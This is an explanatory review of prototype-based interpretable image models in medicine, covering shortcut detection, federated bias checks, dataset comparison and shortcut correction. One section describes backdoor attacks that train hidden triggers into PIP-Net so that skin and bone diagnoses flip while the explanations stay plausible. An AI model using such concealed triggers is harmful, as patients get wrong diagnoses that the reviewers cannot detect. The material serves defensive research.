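Prototypes from the first, unlabelled stage of training can reveal patterns unrelated to the diagnosis. One prototype from the hip data showed that a few X-rays had text in the upper-right corner. This prototype did not influence predictions, but a hospital could use one like it to check whether it had removed patients' names.

In the ankle data, a prototype with a weight for "fracture" represented casts and splints. The X-rays showing them came from follow-up visits and should not have been in the dataset. A model that learned to detect casts would classify these X-rays well but would be no help with a new patient. Nauta and colleagues suggest removing the images in which the prototype appears. Someone should check those images first, because the prototype also matched a few ankles with no cast.

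A prototype for metal hardware in the hand helped reveal a labelling error in MURA. An X-ray was labelled "normal" although it showed metal, which counts as abnormal in that dataset. This is only one example, and the researchers didn't count how many wrong labels a reviewer would find this way, so we can't compare the method with the influence and Shapley rankings for chest X-rays.

Most of the prototypes with the highest weights for "abnormal" in MURA showed plates, screws or artificial joints. Detecting metal is correct by the dataset's definition, but doctors don't need a model to do it. One of the main prototypes for "normal" was rotated text, which looks like a true shortcut.

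### Comparing prototypes with medical knowledge

The researchers judged the remaining fracture prototypes using medical literature and a trauma surgeon's knowledge. For ankles, they used the Weber classification, which divides fractures of the fibula (the thinner bone of the lower leg) into types A, B and C. The most frequent prototype matched type B, the most common type, and responded less strongly to type C. Another marked the bony tip on the inner side of the ankle, where fractures are also common. The images were labelled only "fracture" or "no fracture", so the model had separated these locations by itself.

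The hip prototypes were harder to interpret. The one with the highest weight for "fracture" marked the joint between the thigh bone and its socket, although the fracture was often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the white lines there may be signs of arthritis and bone loss, which become more common with age and make a fracture plausible. A model that relied on these signs instead of the fracture itself could miss a fracture in a 30-year-old. The second prototype was on the fracture in some images and below it in others, and the researchers acknowledge that it might be a shortcut.

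Medical knowledge is more useful for identifying a bad prototype than for confirming a good one. A cast is clearly the wrong reason to predict a fracture, but someone who expects the model to work can find a medical reason for prototypes at many places on a bone. The study discusses selected prototypes and doesn't say what share the surgeon considered relevant. It mentions a few low-weight ankle prototypes on soft tissue with no apparent medical relevance.

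### Switching off the colour charts

The researchers chose ISIC because it has a known shortcut: half of the photographs of benign lesions include coloured calibration charts, and none of the malignant ones do. Using outlines of the charts from earlier work, they classed a prototype as chart-related if at least 20% of the places where it appeared overlapped a chart, and found 43. They then pasted charts into the malignant test images and measured the model's accuracy before and after switching off all 43 prototypes.

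| Test images | All prototypes on | Chart prototypes off |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant with a pasted chart | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign without a chart | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Benign with a chart | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Pasting in a chart made the original model miss almost every cancer, and switching off the prototypes removed most of that effect. This is strong evidence that the model used the shortcut and that the repair worked. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 93.5%. The benign photographs with charts still contained enough other evidence for a correct prediction, based on an average of 2.6 prototypes instead of 13.6.

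The 43 prototypes didn't respond only to charts. The images in the first and third rows contain no charts, yet switching off the prototypes helped the model get about eight more malignant lesions right and made it slightly worse on benign ones. This is unsurprising, because the 20% rule allowed up to 80% of a prototype's appearances to be somewhere else. The repair was also incomplete, because a pasted chart still lowered the share of cancers found by 3.6 points.

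Nauta and colleagues argue that accuracy alone would not have revealed the shortcut. That is true of accuracy on the ordinary test images, where the charts made the model look better. But testing with pasted charts would have exposed the same fault in a network without prototypes. PIP-Net's advantage here was that it could be repaired without further training.

### Hip X-rays from the emergency room

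The second shortcut is a better test of whether prototypes help people discover shortcuts, because the researchers found it by looking through the prototypes. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a hip fracture, 20 appeared only in one type of X-ray view, which the hospital uses in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Many of these patients have a broken hip, so the view predicts a fracture.

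When the researchers switched off the prototypes for this view, the model's scores fell to zero for about half of the images taken from it. They conclude that the model had relied on the view alone for some of these patients. However, a fracture also looks different from a different angle. A prototype that appears only in emergency views might show the edge of the bed, as some did, or a broken bone seen from that side, and switching off either kind could leave a score of zero.

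Emergency X-rays of patients without a fracture would help to show whether the 20 prototypes represent the view or the fracture. If the prototypes are as common in those images as in emergency X-rays with a fracture, they represent the view. If they appear mainly when the hip is broken, some are probably medical evidence that the model should keep. The study doesn't report this comparison or the accuracy after the change.

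Abstaining is safer than a prediction based on a bed, but the model then no longer helps with many of the patients most likely to have a fracture. Nauta and colleagues suggest retraining the final weights after switching prototypes off. A later case describes repairs that retrain the model.

### What mammogram prototypes show

Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), a group that included several of the same researchers, later examined prototypes more systematically in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*. They trained ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++, a ProtoPNet variant, on mammograms with marked lesions. They counted a prototype as relevant if at least one of its ten best-matching patches contained the centre of a lesion. Even by this lenient standard, only 28 to 36% were relevant. Others showed normal tissue, chest muscle or the black background, but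 still had some weight in the predictions.

Somebody looking for faults can switch off prototypes of the background, but mixed prototypes are harder to deal with. One matched both masses and calcifications (calcium deposits), so switching it off would affect both. Duplicates are also a problem, because removing one leaves the others active. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) describes how training tends to drive several prototypes towards the same region of an image, despite loss terms meant to keep them apart. The number of prototypes in PIP-Net also varied between training runs, with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 83, so a developer who retrains the model may have a very different list to check.

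*Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a study from Eindhoven University of Technology, compared prototypes with boxes that physicians had drawn on mammograms and images of bowel polyps. The mean *intersection over union*, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, was 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the overlap varied widely. The study concludes that the prototypes correspond visually to clinically relevant regions but need to be located more accurately.

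That conclusion is hard to judge from the average. A score of 0.25 could come from two boxes of equal size that share 40% of their area, or from a small prototype lying entirely inside a polyp four times as large, which would be quite a good result. Overlap also shows only where a prototype is, not which property of that region the network responds to.

### Birds explained by cars

Two patches can have similar vectors without looking alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that specially designed noise, or even JPEG compression, could make ProtoPNet's explanations misleading.

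In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT, a prototype network based on a vision transformer, to recognise bird species. They then replaced each prototype with the patch from a set of car photographs that had the most similar vector, and trained the model a little more. They repeated the experiment five times with each of three transformers.

| Transformer | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
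|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |

In one explanation, the most important evidence for identifying a small seabird was the similarity between its eye and a headlight. The explanation is accurate in that the model did compare the two vectors, but it doesn't show what the eye and the headlight have in common, which might be their shape, their brightness or something a person wouldn't notice. The same uncertainty applies when the prototype is another bird's eye, but the user is less likely to notice it because the match looks sensible.

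The attack needs full access to the model, and anyone who saw the headlights would be suspicious. It also doesn't work on PIP-Net, which has no stage that replaces prototypes with training patches. Still, it shows that high accuracy is weak evidence that prototypes represent what they appear to.

### Hidden triggers in medical images

Baniecki and Biecek attacked PIP-Net with a *backdoor*, a rule that an attacker trains into a model so that a particular mark, the trigger, changes its prediction. They copied each training image of skin lesions from ISIC and bone X-rays from MURA, added one of four small marks in a randomly chosen corner of the copy, and reversed its label. They then trained the model on the copies and the originals together.

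They tried two versions of the attack. In the *disguising* attack, an extra term in the loss keeps the marked image's features close to those the original model calculated without the mark, so the prediction changes but the explanation hardly does. The *red herring* attack drops this term, so the explanation can show new and misleading evidence for the changed prediction. These results are for ConvNeXt, the type of network that Nauta and colleagues used on their medical images. The success rate is the share of marked images whose prediction changed.

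| Attack | Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising | Skin | 87.6% | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Disguising | Bones | 82.6% | 80.2% | 83.6% |
| Red herring | Skin | 87.6% | 87.6% | 97.3% |
| Red herring | Bones | 82.6% | 82.2% | 95.8% |

A developer who looked through the prototypes would probably not find the trigger, because the training images that illustrate them contain no marks. In one example, the mark changed the prediction by activating a single, medically plausible prototype. Switching that prototype off would remove valid evidence from other patients' predictions, and the backdoor might still work through another prototype. Some explanations did highlight the mark, but Baniecki and Biecek didn't test whether doctors would have noticed the attack.

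Baniecki and Biecek also failed to reproduce PIP-Net's ability to abstain. The original paper reported that a cat and dog classifier accepted only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs as familiar. Their medical models accepted about 65% of bird photographs, and the scores never fell to zero as they were meant to. A hospital therefore can't assume that PIP-Net will abstain on unsuitable images, although it did abstain on many emergency X-rays after the repair.

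Prototypes may not protect the prediction itself either. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested a prototype network on images of ballots and found that it was as vulnerable as ordinary models, judged by accuracy, to attackers who couldn't see its parameters.

### Lung nodules and named features

Deciding in advance what each prototype should represent can make prototypes less ambiguous. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Proto-Caps* for lung nodules, small growths visible on CT scans. Radiologists had rated each nodule's malignancy and eight visual features, such as roundness and the sharpness of its margin. Proto-Caps has a separate vector, or capsule, for each feature. To make a prediction, it replaces each capsule with the nearest prototype for that feature and calculates malignancy from these prototypes.

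The model's malignancy rating was within one point of the radiologists' on a five-point scale in 93.1% of cases. This measure is generous, since a rating of 3 counts as correct when the radiologists' rating is 2, 3 or 4.

The paper's robustness analysis tests whether the model's accuracy depends on its design settings, not whether predictions stay correct for new patients or hospitals. Accuracy stayed between 92.9 and 93.4% with anything from 4 to 64 prototypes for each feature value, and between 92.6 and 93.5% when the researchers changed the length of the capsules. Adding four capsules that weren't tied to a named feature cut accuracy to 78.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points, while adding eight or 16 cut it to about 90%. Gallée and colleagues leave differences between hospitals to future work.

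They also tested whether the named features explain the malignancy rating. They used whether each feature prediction was right to predict whether the malignancy rating was right, with 94.1% accuracy. This is only slightly better than always guessing "right", which would have been 93.1% accurate, though they call the relationship strong. Their other test is somewhat better evidence. The parts of a capsule that mattered for its feature also tended to matter for malignancy, with average correlations of 0.62 and 0.54 by two methods.

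When the researchers trained the model without feature labels, it still predicted malignancy with 92.4% accuracy. As with the car prototypes, a model can perform well even if people can't interpret its prototypes. This matters when doctors see the explanations, because they tended to mislead six radiologists when the model was wrong. The fetal ultrasound case covers clinicians' use of prototypes in more detail.

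### Testing a prototype before switching it off

Switching off a prototype is a direct repair only if its pictures show what the network responds to. The researchers changed the images and measured the predictions to confirm that this held fairly well for the colour charts, since the prototype pictures alone could not have shown it.

A developer can run a similar check on a single prototype. If the prototype seems to represent a cast, covering the cast in an X-ray should lower its presence score, and covering a similar area elsewhere should not. After switching the prototype off, the developer should check that adding or removing a cast no longer changes the prediction, because a duplicate prototype may remain. Accuracy on ankles without casts should stay the same. If it falls, the prototype also represented something useful.

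Baniecki and Biecek deliberately concealed the trigger during training, so their attacks don't show that ordinary shortcuts are this hard to find. A common object such as a colour chart is likely to get its own prototypes during PIP-Net's first stage of training, which makes it easier to find. A rare mark may not get its own prototypes, and a developer who doesn't suspect it won't know what to cover or paste. A clean-looking set of prototypes is therefore weak evidence that a model from an untrusted supplier is safe.

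## Chest X-rays from several hospitals: comparing group prototypes

A developer can recognise a bad prototype only by looking at the images behind it, but privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing their X-rays with each other. A shortcut in one hospital's data can therefore enter a shared model without the other hospitals noticing. Naumova, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *MyThisYourThat for interpretable identification of systematic bias in federated learning*, tested whether hospitals could find such a shortcut by comparing prototypes instead of images.

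### Four hospitals made from one

In *federated learning*, each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own patients' data and sends the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages the parameters and sends the result back for another round of training.

Naumova and colleagues simulated this with CheXpert, the X-ray collection used in the search for wrong labels. They divided its images randomly among four "hospitals", so the hospitals had the same scanners and a similar mix of patients until the researchers planted a difference. The hospitals trained ProtoPNets, the prototype networks from the previous case, with ten prototypes per class. The two tasks were detecting cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and detecting pleural effusion.

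The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results without any planted bias.

| Model | Enlarged heart | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the images in one place | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| Trained by one hospital alone | 71.6% | 70.7% |
| Joint model, all parameters shared | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Joint model, only prototypes and final weights shared | 63.7% | 63.8% |

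Sharing all the parameters gave most of the benefit of pooling the images, but sharing only some was worse than not cooperating at all. With partial sharing, each hospital kept its own earlier layers, which determine what a prototype's numbers mean, so the server may have been averaging numbers that no longer meant the same thing across hospitals.

### A shortcut at one hospital

The researchers then added a shortcut to one hospital's data. For the heart task, they put a small red emoji on that hospital's X-rays of enlarged hearts. For the effusion task, they replaced its effusion images with X-rays showing chest drains, which doctors insert to remove the fluid.

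| Model | Shortcut | Biased hospital's images | Other hospitals' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hospital's own | Emoji | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Joint, all parameters shared | Emoji | 61.5% | 55.9% |
| Biased hospital's own | Drain | 73.2% | 50.4% |
| Joint, all parameters shared | Drain | 49.7% | 50.0% |

The biased hospital's own model seemed perfect on its emoji images but was useless elsewhere. A single biased hospital out of four also reduced the joint model's performance to near chance.

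The drain result may overstate the effect of the shortcut. Naumova and colleagues note that the replacement X-rays may no longer show an effusion, because a drain could already have removed the fluid. The biased hospital therefore probably had wrong labels as well as a shortcut, and the study can't separate their effects.

### What each hospital can see

The diagnostic procedure has four steps:

1. Each hospital trains a model on its own images, which gives it local prototypes.
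2. The hospitals train the joint model through the server, which averages their prototypes into global ones.
3. Each hospital finds the patches in its own test images that best match the local and the global prototypes.
4. Staff, ideally with a radiologist, compare the two sets of patches. A large difference suggests that the hospitals' data don't fit together.

When the bias came from an emoji, only the biased hospital could detect the problem by comparing prototypes, because its local prototype marked the emoji while the global one marked the heart. At the other three hospitals, both prototypes marked the heart. Their only warning was the joint model's accuracy of 56%, compared with about 72% for their own models.

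The predictions were barely better than guessing even when all the parameters were averaged, though Naumova and colleagues write that this averaging levelled out the emoji's effect completely. They may be right about the prototypes' positions.

In the case of the drains, the other hospitals could detect the problem because their local prototypes differed from the global ones. The global prototypes and the biased hospital's local prototypes marked the upper chest, where drains are common, while the other hospitals' prototypes marked the bottom of the lungs, where fluid collects. The researchers suggest that the drain prototype dominated partly because some of the other hospitals' images also contained drains.

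This is a problem for the procedure because the researchers advise hospitals that see a large difference to leave the group or improve their data. In the drain experiment, the three sound hospitals would have followed this advice and the faulty one would have stayed. A radiologist could tell the sound hospitals that the global prototype was the wrong one, but not which hospital it came from.

The hospitals can identify the source by sharing their local models and running them on one another's images, which Naumova and colleagues also demonstrate. On an X-ray without an emoji, the biased hospital's prototype tended to mark the corner where the emoji would have been. A hospital that saw this would know which model was at fault, though it might not guess that an emoji was the cause.

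### What stays private

The X-rays never leave the hospital, but a model's parameters can reveal information about its training images. Naumova and colleagues acknowledge that this risk grows with the number of parameters shared, but they didn't measure it. Sharing only the prototypes and final weights gives an attacker fewer parameters to exploit, but it also makes the local and global prototypes more alike, so a bias is harder to see.

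Prototypes aren't necessarily safe to share either. *FedHide* (2024) proposes sending approximate stand-ins because the prototypes themselves could leak information. Its tests on small colour photographs included an attack that reconstructs images from a model's gradients. The settings used to make the stand-ins affected how much the attack recovered.

### Counting patients around each prototype

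A hospital that is offered a trained model needs to know how its patients differ from those in the training data. *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) presents a set of tools for comparing two datasets. One tool produces statements such as "Dataset B contains fewer examples that look like this" and illustrates them with a prototype.

Their heart-signal example compares 16,058 pulse recordings from smartwatches with 3,000 that a computer program simulated. A network first learned prototypes from the real recordings while learning to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The researchers then assigned every recording, real or simulated, to its nearest prototype and calculated two differences for each prototype:

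- the percentage of real recordings assigned to it minus the percentage of simulated ones;
- the average distance of those real recordings from the prototype minus the average distance of the simulated ones.

The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Babbar and colleagues found.

| Prototype | Real | Simulated | Difference in share | Difference in average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
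| 1 | 30% | 5% | +25 points | 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02 |
| 2 | 20% | 75% | −55 points | 0.11 − 0.10 = +0.01 |
| 3 | 25% | 18% | +7 points | 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01 |
| 4 | 25% | 2% | +23 points | 0.12 − 0.13 = −0.01 |

The distances are similar, so the simulated signals resemble the real ones near each prototype. The shares are very different, with too many simulated signals like prototype 2 and too few like prototypes 1 and 4. The surplus and the shortages aren't independent findings, because the differences in share always add up to zero.

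Babbar and colleagues recommend adding more irregular noise to the simulation, like that in prototypes 1 and 4. The fix is specific and plausible, but they don't report trying it. The small differences in distance also reflect only features that matter for detecting atrial fibrillation, since those are what the network learned.

### Influential examples of a difference

For tables of measurements, the toolbox can also find the individual cases most responsible for a difference between datasets. It first calculates how much each feature matters to the prediction for each person. A second classifier then uses these importance scores to predict which dataset each person came from, and influence scores identify the people who help this classifier most. In the readmission case, influence scores instead traced a domain mismatch through errors in the medical prediction.

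The formula used by Babbar and colleagues selects the cases most helpful to the classifier, as the method requires. They describe these cases as the most detrimental, apparently by mistake, because removing detrimental cases would make the datasets easier to tell apart.

One test of the method used credit records to compare two groups of loan applicants with different risk scores. From one group of 4,559 people, the method selected 50, of whom 44 had defaulted despite almost spotless records. Removing these 50 made the importance of several features more similar in the two groups. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a few patients with a serious diagnosis despite normal test results.

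### Differences that prototypes miss

An emoji is far easier to spot than most differences between hospitals. Babbar and colleagues' mammogram test was also fairly easy. They introduced the difference themselves by building one dataset with denser breast tissue than the other. They then trained a prototype network to tell the two apart and concluded from four prototypes per dataset that density was the main difference. They reached the same conclusion on five resampled versions of the data, so the result is stable.

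The two datasets also differed in the number of images per patient, which the prototypes didn't show. The 27,224 densest images in one came from 8,456 patients, about three images each, while the 27,224 least dense images in the other came from 2,715 patients, about ten each. Babbar and colleagues acknowledge that their prototypes don't necessarily capture every difference.

Some differences affect the predictions but are almost invisible in the images. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on bird photographs after strongly compressing the images of half the species, as might happen when data come from several sources. People could barely see the compression, but when the researchers gave the networks uncompressed versions of test images from those species, the similarity to the prototypes fell sharply. The networks had learned to use the compression, and the pictures of the prototypes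 did not show this. Two hospitals that save X-rays differently could compare prototypes and miss the same problem.

A change in patient mix may leave the prototypes unchanged. If one hospital treats twice as many people over 80 as another, its effusion prototype will probably still mark the bottom of the lungs. Counting the patients nearest each prototype is more likely to reveal the difference, but only if older and younger patients tend to be closest to different prototypes.

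Averaging can also hide differences. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *FedHPro* that averaged prototypes lean towards the dominant sources of data. In their test on digits from four sources, a standard method based on averaging was 97% accurate on the easiest source and 53% on the hardest. Fitting the global prototypes to gradients from real images, along with other changes to the training, raised accuracy on the hardest source to 63%. Much of the gap must be due to that source's images being harder, but a small hospital with unusual patients could be at a similar disadvantage.

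### Patients without a prototype

A rare group may never get a prototype of its own. *FedProIn* (Kumar, Garg and Sundaresan, 2026) describes how this happens when a network has several prototypes per class. Each training image updates only the nearest prototype of its own class and the nearest one from a competing class. A prototype that could represent a rare subtype is seldom the nearest, so it hardly changes during training.

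Federated averaging can then erase what one hospital has learned. Suppose hospital A has 900 images and none of a rare subtype, while hospital B has 100 images, 20 of which are closest to the subtype's prototype. If the server weights the hospitals by size, 90% of the global prototype comes from A, which never used it. Kumar and colleagues weight each hospital by how often it used the prototype:

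global prototype = Σ (uses at hospital i × prototype from hospital i) / Σ (uses at hospital i)

In this example, the global prototype comes entirely from B.

The full method also limits how far each hospital's features and prototypes drift from the global ones. On ten simulated hospitals with uneven data, it reached 81.1% accuracy on skin lesions, compared with 78.1% for ordinary federated averaging, and 95.8% on blood cells, compared with 94.8%. These overall figures don't show whether the rare subtypes benefited. On the blood cells, the method worked best with one prototype per class, which leaves no separate prototype for a subtype.

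Another approach is to spread the prototypes out. Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2024), in *Pantypes*, point out that prototypes can all differ and still cover only a small part of the data, leaving small groups hidden. They added a penalty that grows as the volume spanned by a class's prototypes shrinks. On handwritten digits, the prototypes for "1" then included left-handed and right-handed versions and one with a horizontal base, with no loss of accuracy. They didn't test medical images. The penalty can push a prototype into a region with no data, so they suggest removing prototypes that aren't the closest to any training image.

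Babbar and colleagues measure coverage directly, as the share of cases whose similarity to at least one prototype exceeds a threshold, averaged over many thresholds. But if 2% of patients resemble no prototype, they can lower this score by at most 2 points out of 100, so coverage needs to be calculated separately for each patient group.

### Checks before adopting a model

A hospital should first test the model on its own labelled X-rays and, if it has a locally trained model, compare the two. In the four-hospital study, this would have exposed both shortcuts at the three unbiased hospitals without any prototypes. The biased hospital also needs images from elsewhere, or images with the suspected shortcut removed, because a model that uses the shortcut scores well on that hospital's own test set.

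Next, a radiologist can view the model's prototypes on local images, including the prototypes for healthy patients. The emoji changed those too, and some prototypes for a normal heart marked the empty corner where the emoji would have been. The hospital can also check for invisible differences by re-saving some X-rays with the supplier's compression settings and seeing whether the predictions change.

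The supplier can also provide the percentage of its training patients closest to each prototype, which reveals much less than the images would. The hospital then calculates the same percentages for its own patients. With 200 X-rays, a share of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so small differences may be due to chance.

Every patient has a nearest prototype, even a patient who resembles none of the prototypes, and an average distance can hide such patients. If 98% of patients are at a distance of 0.10 and 2% are at 0.60, the average is still only 0.11. The hospital should therefore look at the most distant patients individually. It could also learn prototypes from its own data and look for ones with few matches among the supplier's patients. *Prototype-based Dataset Comparison* (2023) learns prototypes from both datasets together, so neither has to be chosen as the reference, but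 this requires access to both sets of images.

Finally, the hospital should check accuracy and distance from the prototypes for combinations of patient groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes how a model can seem fair to each group separately but fail where they overlap. For example, a model might do well on women and on people over 80 but badly on women over 80. If women over 80 are both far from every prototype and often misclassified, the hospital has good reason to ask for more training data from such patients before using the model on them.

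## Four medical tasks: a cycle of finding, removing and retesting shortcuts

Finding a shortcut doesn't remove it, and a repair can fail or cause new errors. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended a procedure called Reveal2Revise that covers the whole job in four steps:

1. *Reveal*: look for training images, or parts of the network, that suggest a shortcut.
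2. *Model*: build a detector for the shortcut from a few confirmed examples.
3. *Revise*: change the network so that its predictions depend less on the shortcut.
4. *Evaluate*: test the revised network with and without the shortcut, then start again.

The researchers tried the cycle on three image datasets and one set of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity over time. The data already contained some shortcuts, and the researchers added one more to each dataset.

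| Task | Data | Planted shortcut | Real shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 25,331 skin photographs | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope, on 20% of melanomas | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers |
| Digestive disease | 10,662 endoscopy images | Timestamp on 10% of diseased cases | Insertion tubes |
| Enlarged heart | 28,878 chest X-rays | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts | Pacemakers |
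| Heart conditions | 21,837 ECGs | Constant signal in one second of one lead, in 50% of cases with a thickened left ventricle | None studied |

The black circle example illustrates the whole procedure. A ResNet50 trained on the altered photographs classified 87% of ordinary test images correctly. When the researchers added the circle to every test image, the model's accuracy fell to 28%, and the share of non-melanoma lesions it labelled as melanoma rose from 2% to 85%. The researchers knew to run this test because they had planted the circle, but a developer would first have to discover the shortcut.

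### Finding suspicious images and neurons

The search begins by calculating how much each neuron contributed to each prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation does this by dividing the prediction's score among the neurons of each layer in turn, from the output back towards the image. Here are invented scores for four images classified as melanoma. The developer wouldn't yet know what each neuron responds to.

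| | Neuron 1 (dark colour) | Neuron 2 (irregular edge) | Neuron 3 (black circle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Image B | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Image C | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Image D | 0 | 1 | 8 |

From the data side, the developer compares the rows by cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows with the same proportions and 0 for rows with nothing in common. The similarity is 0.98 between A and B, 0.99 between C and D, and less than 0.10 for every other pair. The images therefore fall into two groups, and the developer finds the circle by looking at C and D.

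From the model side, the developer compares the columns. Neurons 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.95, but neuron 3's similarity to each is only about 0.1. The developer then looks at the images in which neuron 3 contributed most.

Because there are thousands of images and hundreds of neurons, a program plots the similarities on a two-dimensional map, and the developer looks for isolated clusters. In the ResNet50, clusters of images and clusters of neurons both revealed the circle. Another cluster of images had a different kind of black circle, which was apparently already in the dataset.

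Neither clustering images nor examining neurons finds every shortcut. X-rays with extra brightness formed a clear cluster, but no group of neurons obviously represented the brightness. In earlier work on hand X-rays, *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) found a shortcut only by examining neurons. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand, and because the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a small child's hand. A network could therefore estimate the age of the bones from the size of the letter.

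A very common shortcut may not look unusual. Half of the ECGs with a thickened ventricle contained the planted signal, so they formed one of the main groups rather than outliers. Pahde and colleagues found the shortcut with a method that summarises each group of rows by a prototype, which here represents one way the network reaches a diagnosis. One prototype relied on the planted signal and covered 50% of the test recordings for that diagnosis.

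An expert then has to decide whether each cluster is a fault, because a rare but valid sign of disease can also form a cluster. For melanoma, Pahde and colleagues found neurons that responded to a bluish tint, which they list as an artefact. The tint might come from the camera, but dermatologists also count some blue-white colouring as a sign of melanoma. The researchers recommend that developers and medical experts examine the clusters together, but they report no test of how reliably such a group would judge them.

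### From a few examples to a detector

The confirmed images become training data for a small detector. The developer collects the network's *activations*, the output values of its neurons, for images with and without the circle. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and its weights form a *concept activation vector*, h. For any other image x with activations a(x), the detector computes

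bias score = hᵀ a(x)

The developer ranks the unchecked images by this score, and the expert looks at the highest-scoring ones and corrects their shortcut labels. The developer retrains the detector on the corrected labels and repeats the process until the labels stop changing.

For the circle, a detector on the ResNet50's third block of layers had an AUC of 0.98, while the best single neuron in that block had an AUC of only 0.76. For pacemakers, the choice of layer made a large difference, with an AUC of 0.97 in the third block but 0.76 in the first. Some high-scoring images that earlier annotators had marked as free of rulers or pacemakers turned out to contain one.

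These detectors seem to have learned from the datasets' existing shortcut labels, or from the researchers' records of where they had planted shortcuts. The results therefore don't show how well the cycle works when an expert starts with only a handful of images.

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler detector. An expert labels a few images with and without the shortcut, spread evenly over the diagnoses. The program averages the features of each set to get two prototypes, then gives every other image the label of the more similar prototype. Without the even spread, the prototypes could differ in disease as well as in the shortcut.

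For some repairs, the developer also needs a mask showing where the shortcut is in each image. Pahde and colleagues produce this mask by tracing the bias score back to the pixels. This worked fairly well for timestamps, but for the circle it marked only the border, and the overlap with the true area was at most 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Changing the network

Pahde and colleagues compared four corrections. Two of them continue training with a penalty added to the usual loss:

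total loss = loss on the diagnosis + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR), the penalty is the squared gradient of the prediction with respect to the pixels inside the mask. It is large if small changes to the shortcut's pixels would change the prediction. *RR-ClArC* penalises how fast the prediction changes as the activations move in the direction h. This needs no mask, so it can also correct a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as brightness.

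Like switching off a prototype, *P-ClArC* requires no further training. During each prediction, it shifts the network's activations along h until they match the average for images without the shortcut. The *reactive* version does this only under a set condition, such as when the detector finds the shortcut in the image.

Suppose the melanoma score is 2 × edge + 3 × circle. The gradient in the direction of the circle is 3, so RR-ClArC's penalty is 3² = 9, and training pushes the circle's weight towards 0. P-ClArC keeps the weight at 3 but gives the circle neuron the same value for every image, so the circle can no longer make one lesion score higher than another.

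The best direction for detecting a shortcut isn't always the best one for removing it. Suppose the circle raises neuron 1 by 1, while a longer exposure raises neurons 1 and 2 equally. Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is a good detector because the effect of exposure cancels out, but the circle doesn't change neuron 2, so a correction along this direction would wrongly alter that neuron. For corrections, Pahde and colleagues recommend a different vector, which for a yes-or-no shortcut equals the average activation with the shortcut minus the average without it. In this example, that vector correctly contains only neuron 1.

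The table shows the ResNet50's accuracy on test images without and with the planted shortcut. For RRR, the researchers used the true masks.

| Correction | Melanoma: without / with | Digestive disease: without / with | Enlarged heart: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 28% | 97% / 62% | 81% / 44% |
| RRR | 84% / 51% | 97% / 82% | – |
| RR-ClArC | 86% / 76% | 97% / 96% | 82% / 79% |
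| P-ClArC | 82% / 59% | 83% / 92% | 72% / 76% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87% / 60% | 97% / 92% | 81% / 76% |

RR-ClArC removed most of the damage in all three tasks with almost no loss of performance on ordinary images. RRR raised accuracy on melanoma images with the circle to only 43 or 44% when it used the computed masks instead of the true ones.

P-ClArC edits every image, which can reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. In a different network, VGG16, it cut accuracy on ordinary skin images from 85% to 42%, presumably because the direction h also contained information about the lesions. The reactive version kept accuracy at 84%.

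On the ECGs, overall accuracy was a poor measure of the shortcut's effect. The planted signal lowered accuracy only from 96% to 94%, but with it the network wrongly predicted a thickened ventricle in 43% of recordings without one. RR-ClArC reduced this false positive rate to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%.

### Deleting, relabelling, collecting or penalising

A developer could also repair the data instead of the network. Each option has its own way of failing.

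| Repair | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the images | Enough images of the same disease lack the shortcut | The model loses real cases, and images the detector missed still contain the shortcut |
| Relabel them | The diagnosis is wrong | Changing a correct diagnosis adds label noise |
| Collect more | Images can be found that break the link between shortcut and disease | The new images may contain another shortcut |
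| Penalise use of the shortcut | The detector is accurate | The penalty also suppresses medical evidence, or the network represents the shortcut in another way |

Deleting every melanoma with a circle would break the link between circles and melanoma, but it would also remove a fifth of the melanomas. Relabelling would be a mistake because those lesions are melanomas. It suits correcting wrong diagnoses, such as those the Shapley ranking helped find in chest X-rays. The most direct repair would be to collect photographs of harmless lesions with black circles. Pahde and colleagues didn't test these options against their penalties. They avoided changing the training data because that requires access to the full dataset and complete retraining in every round.

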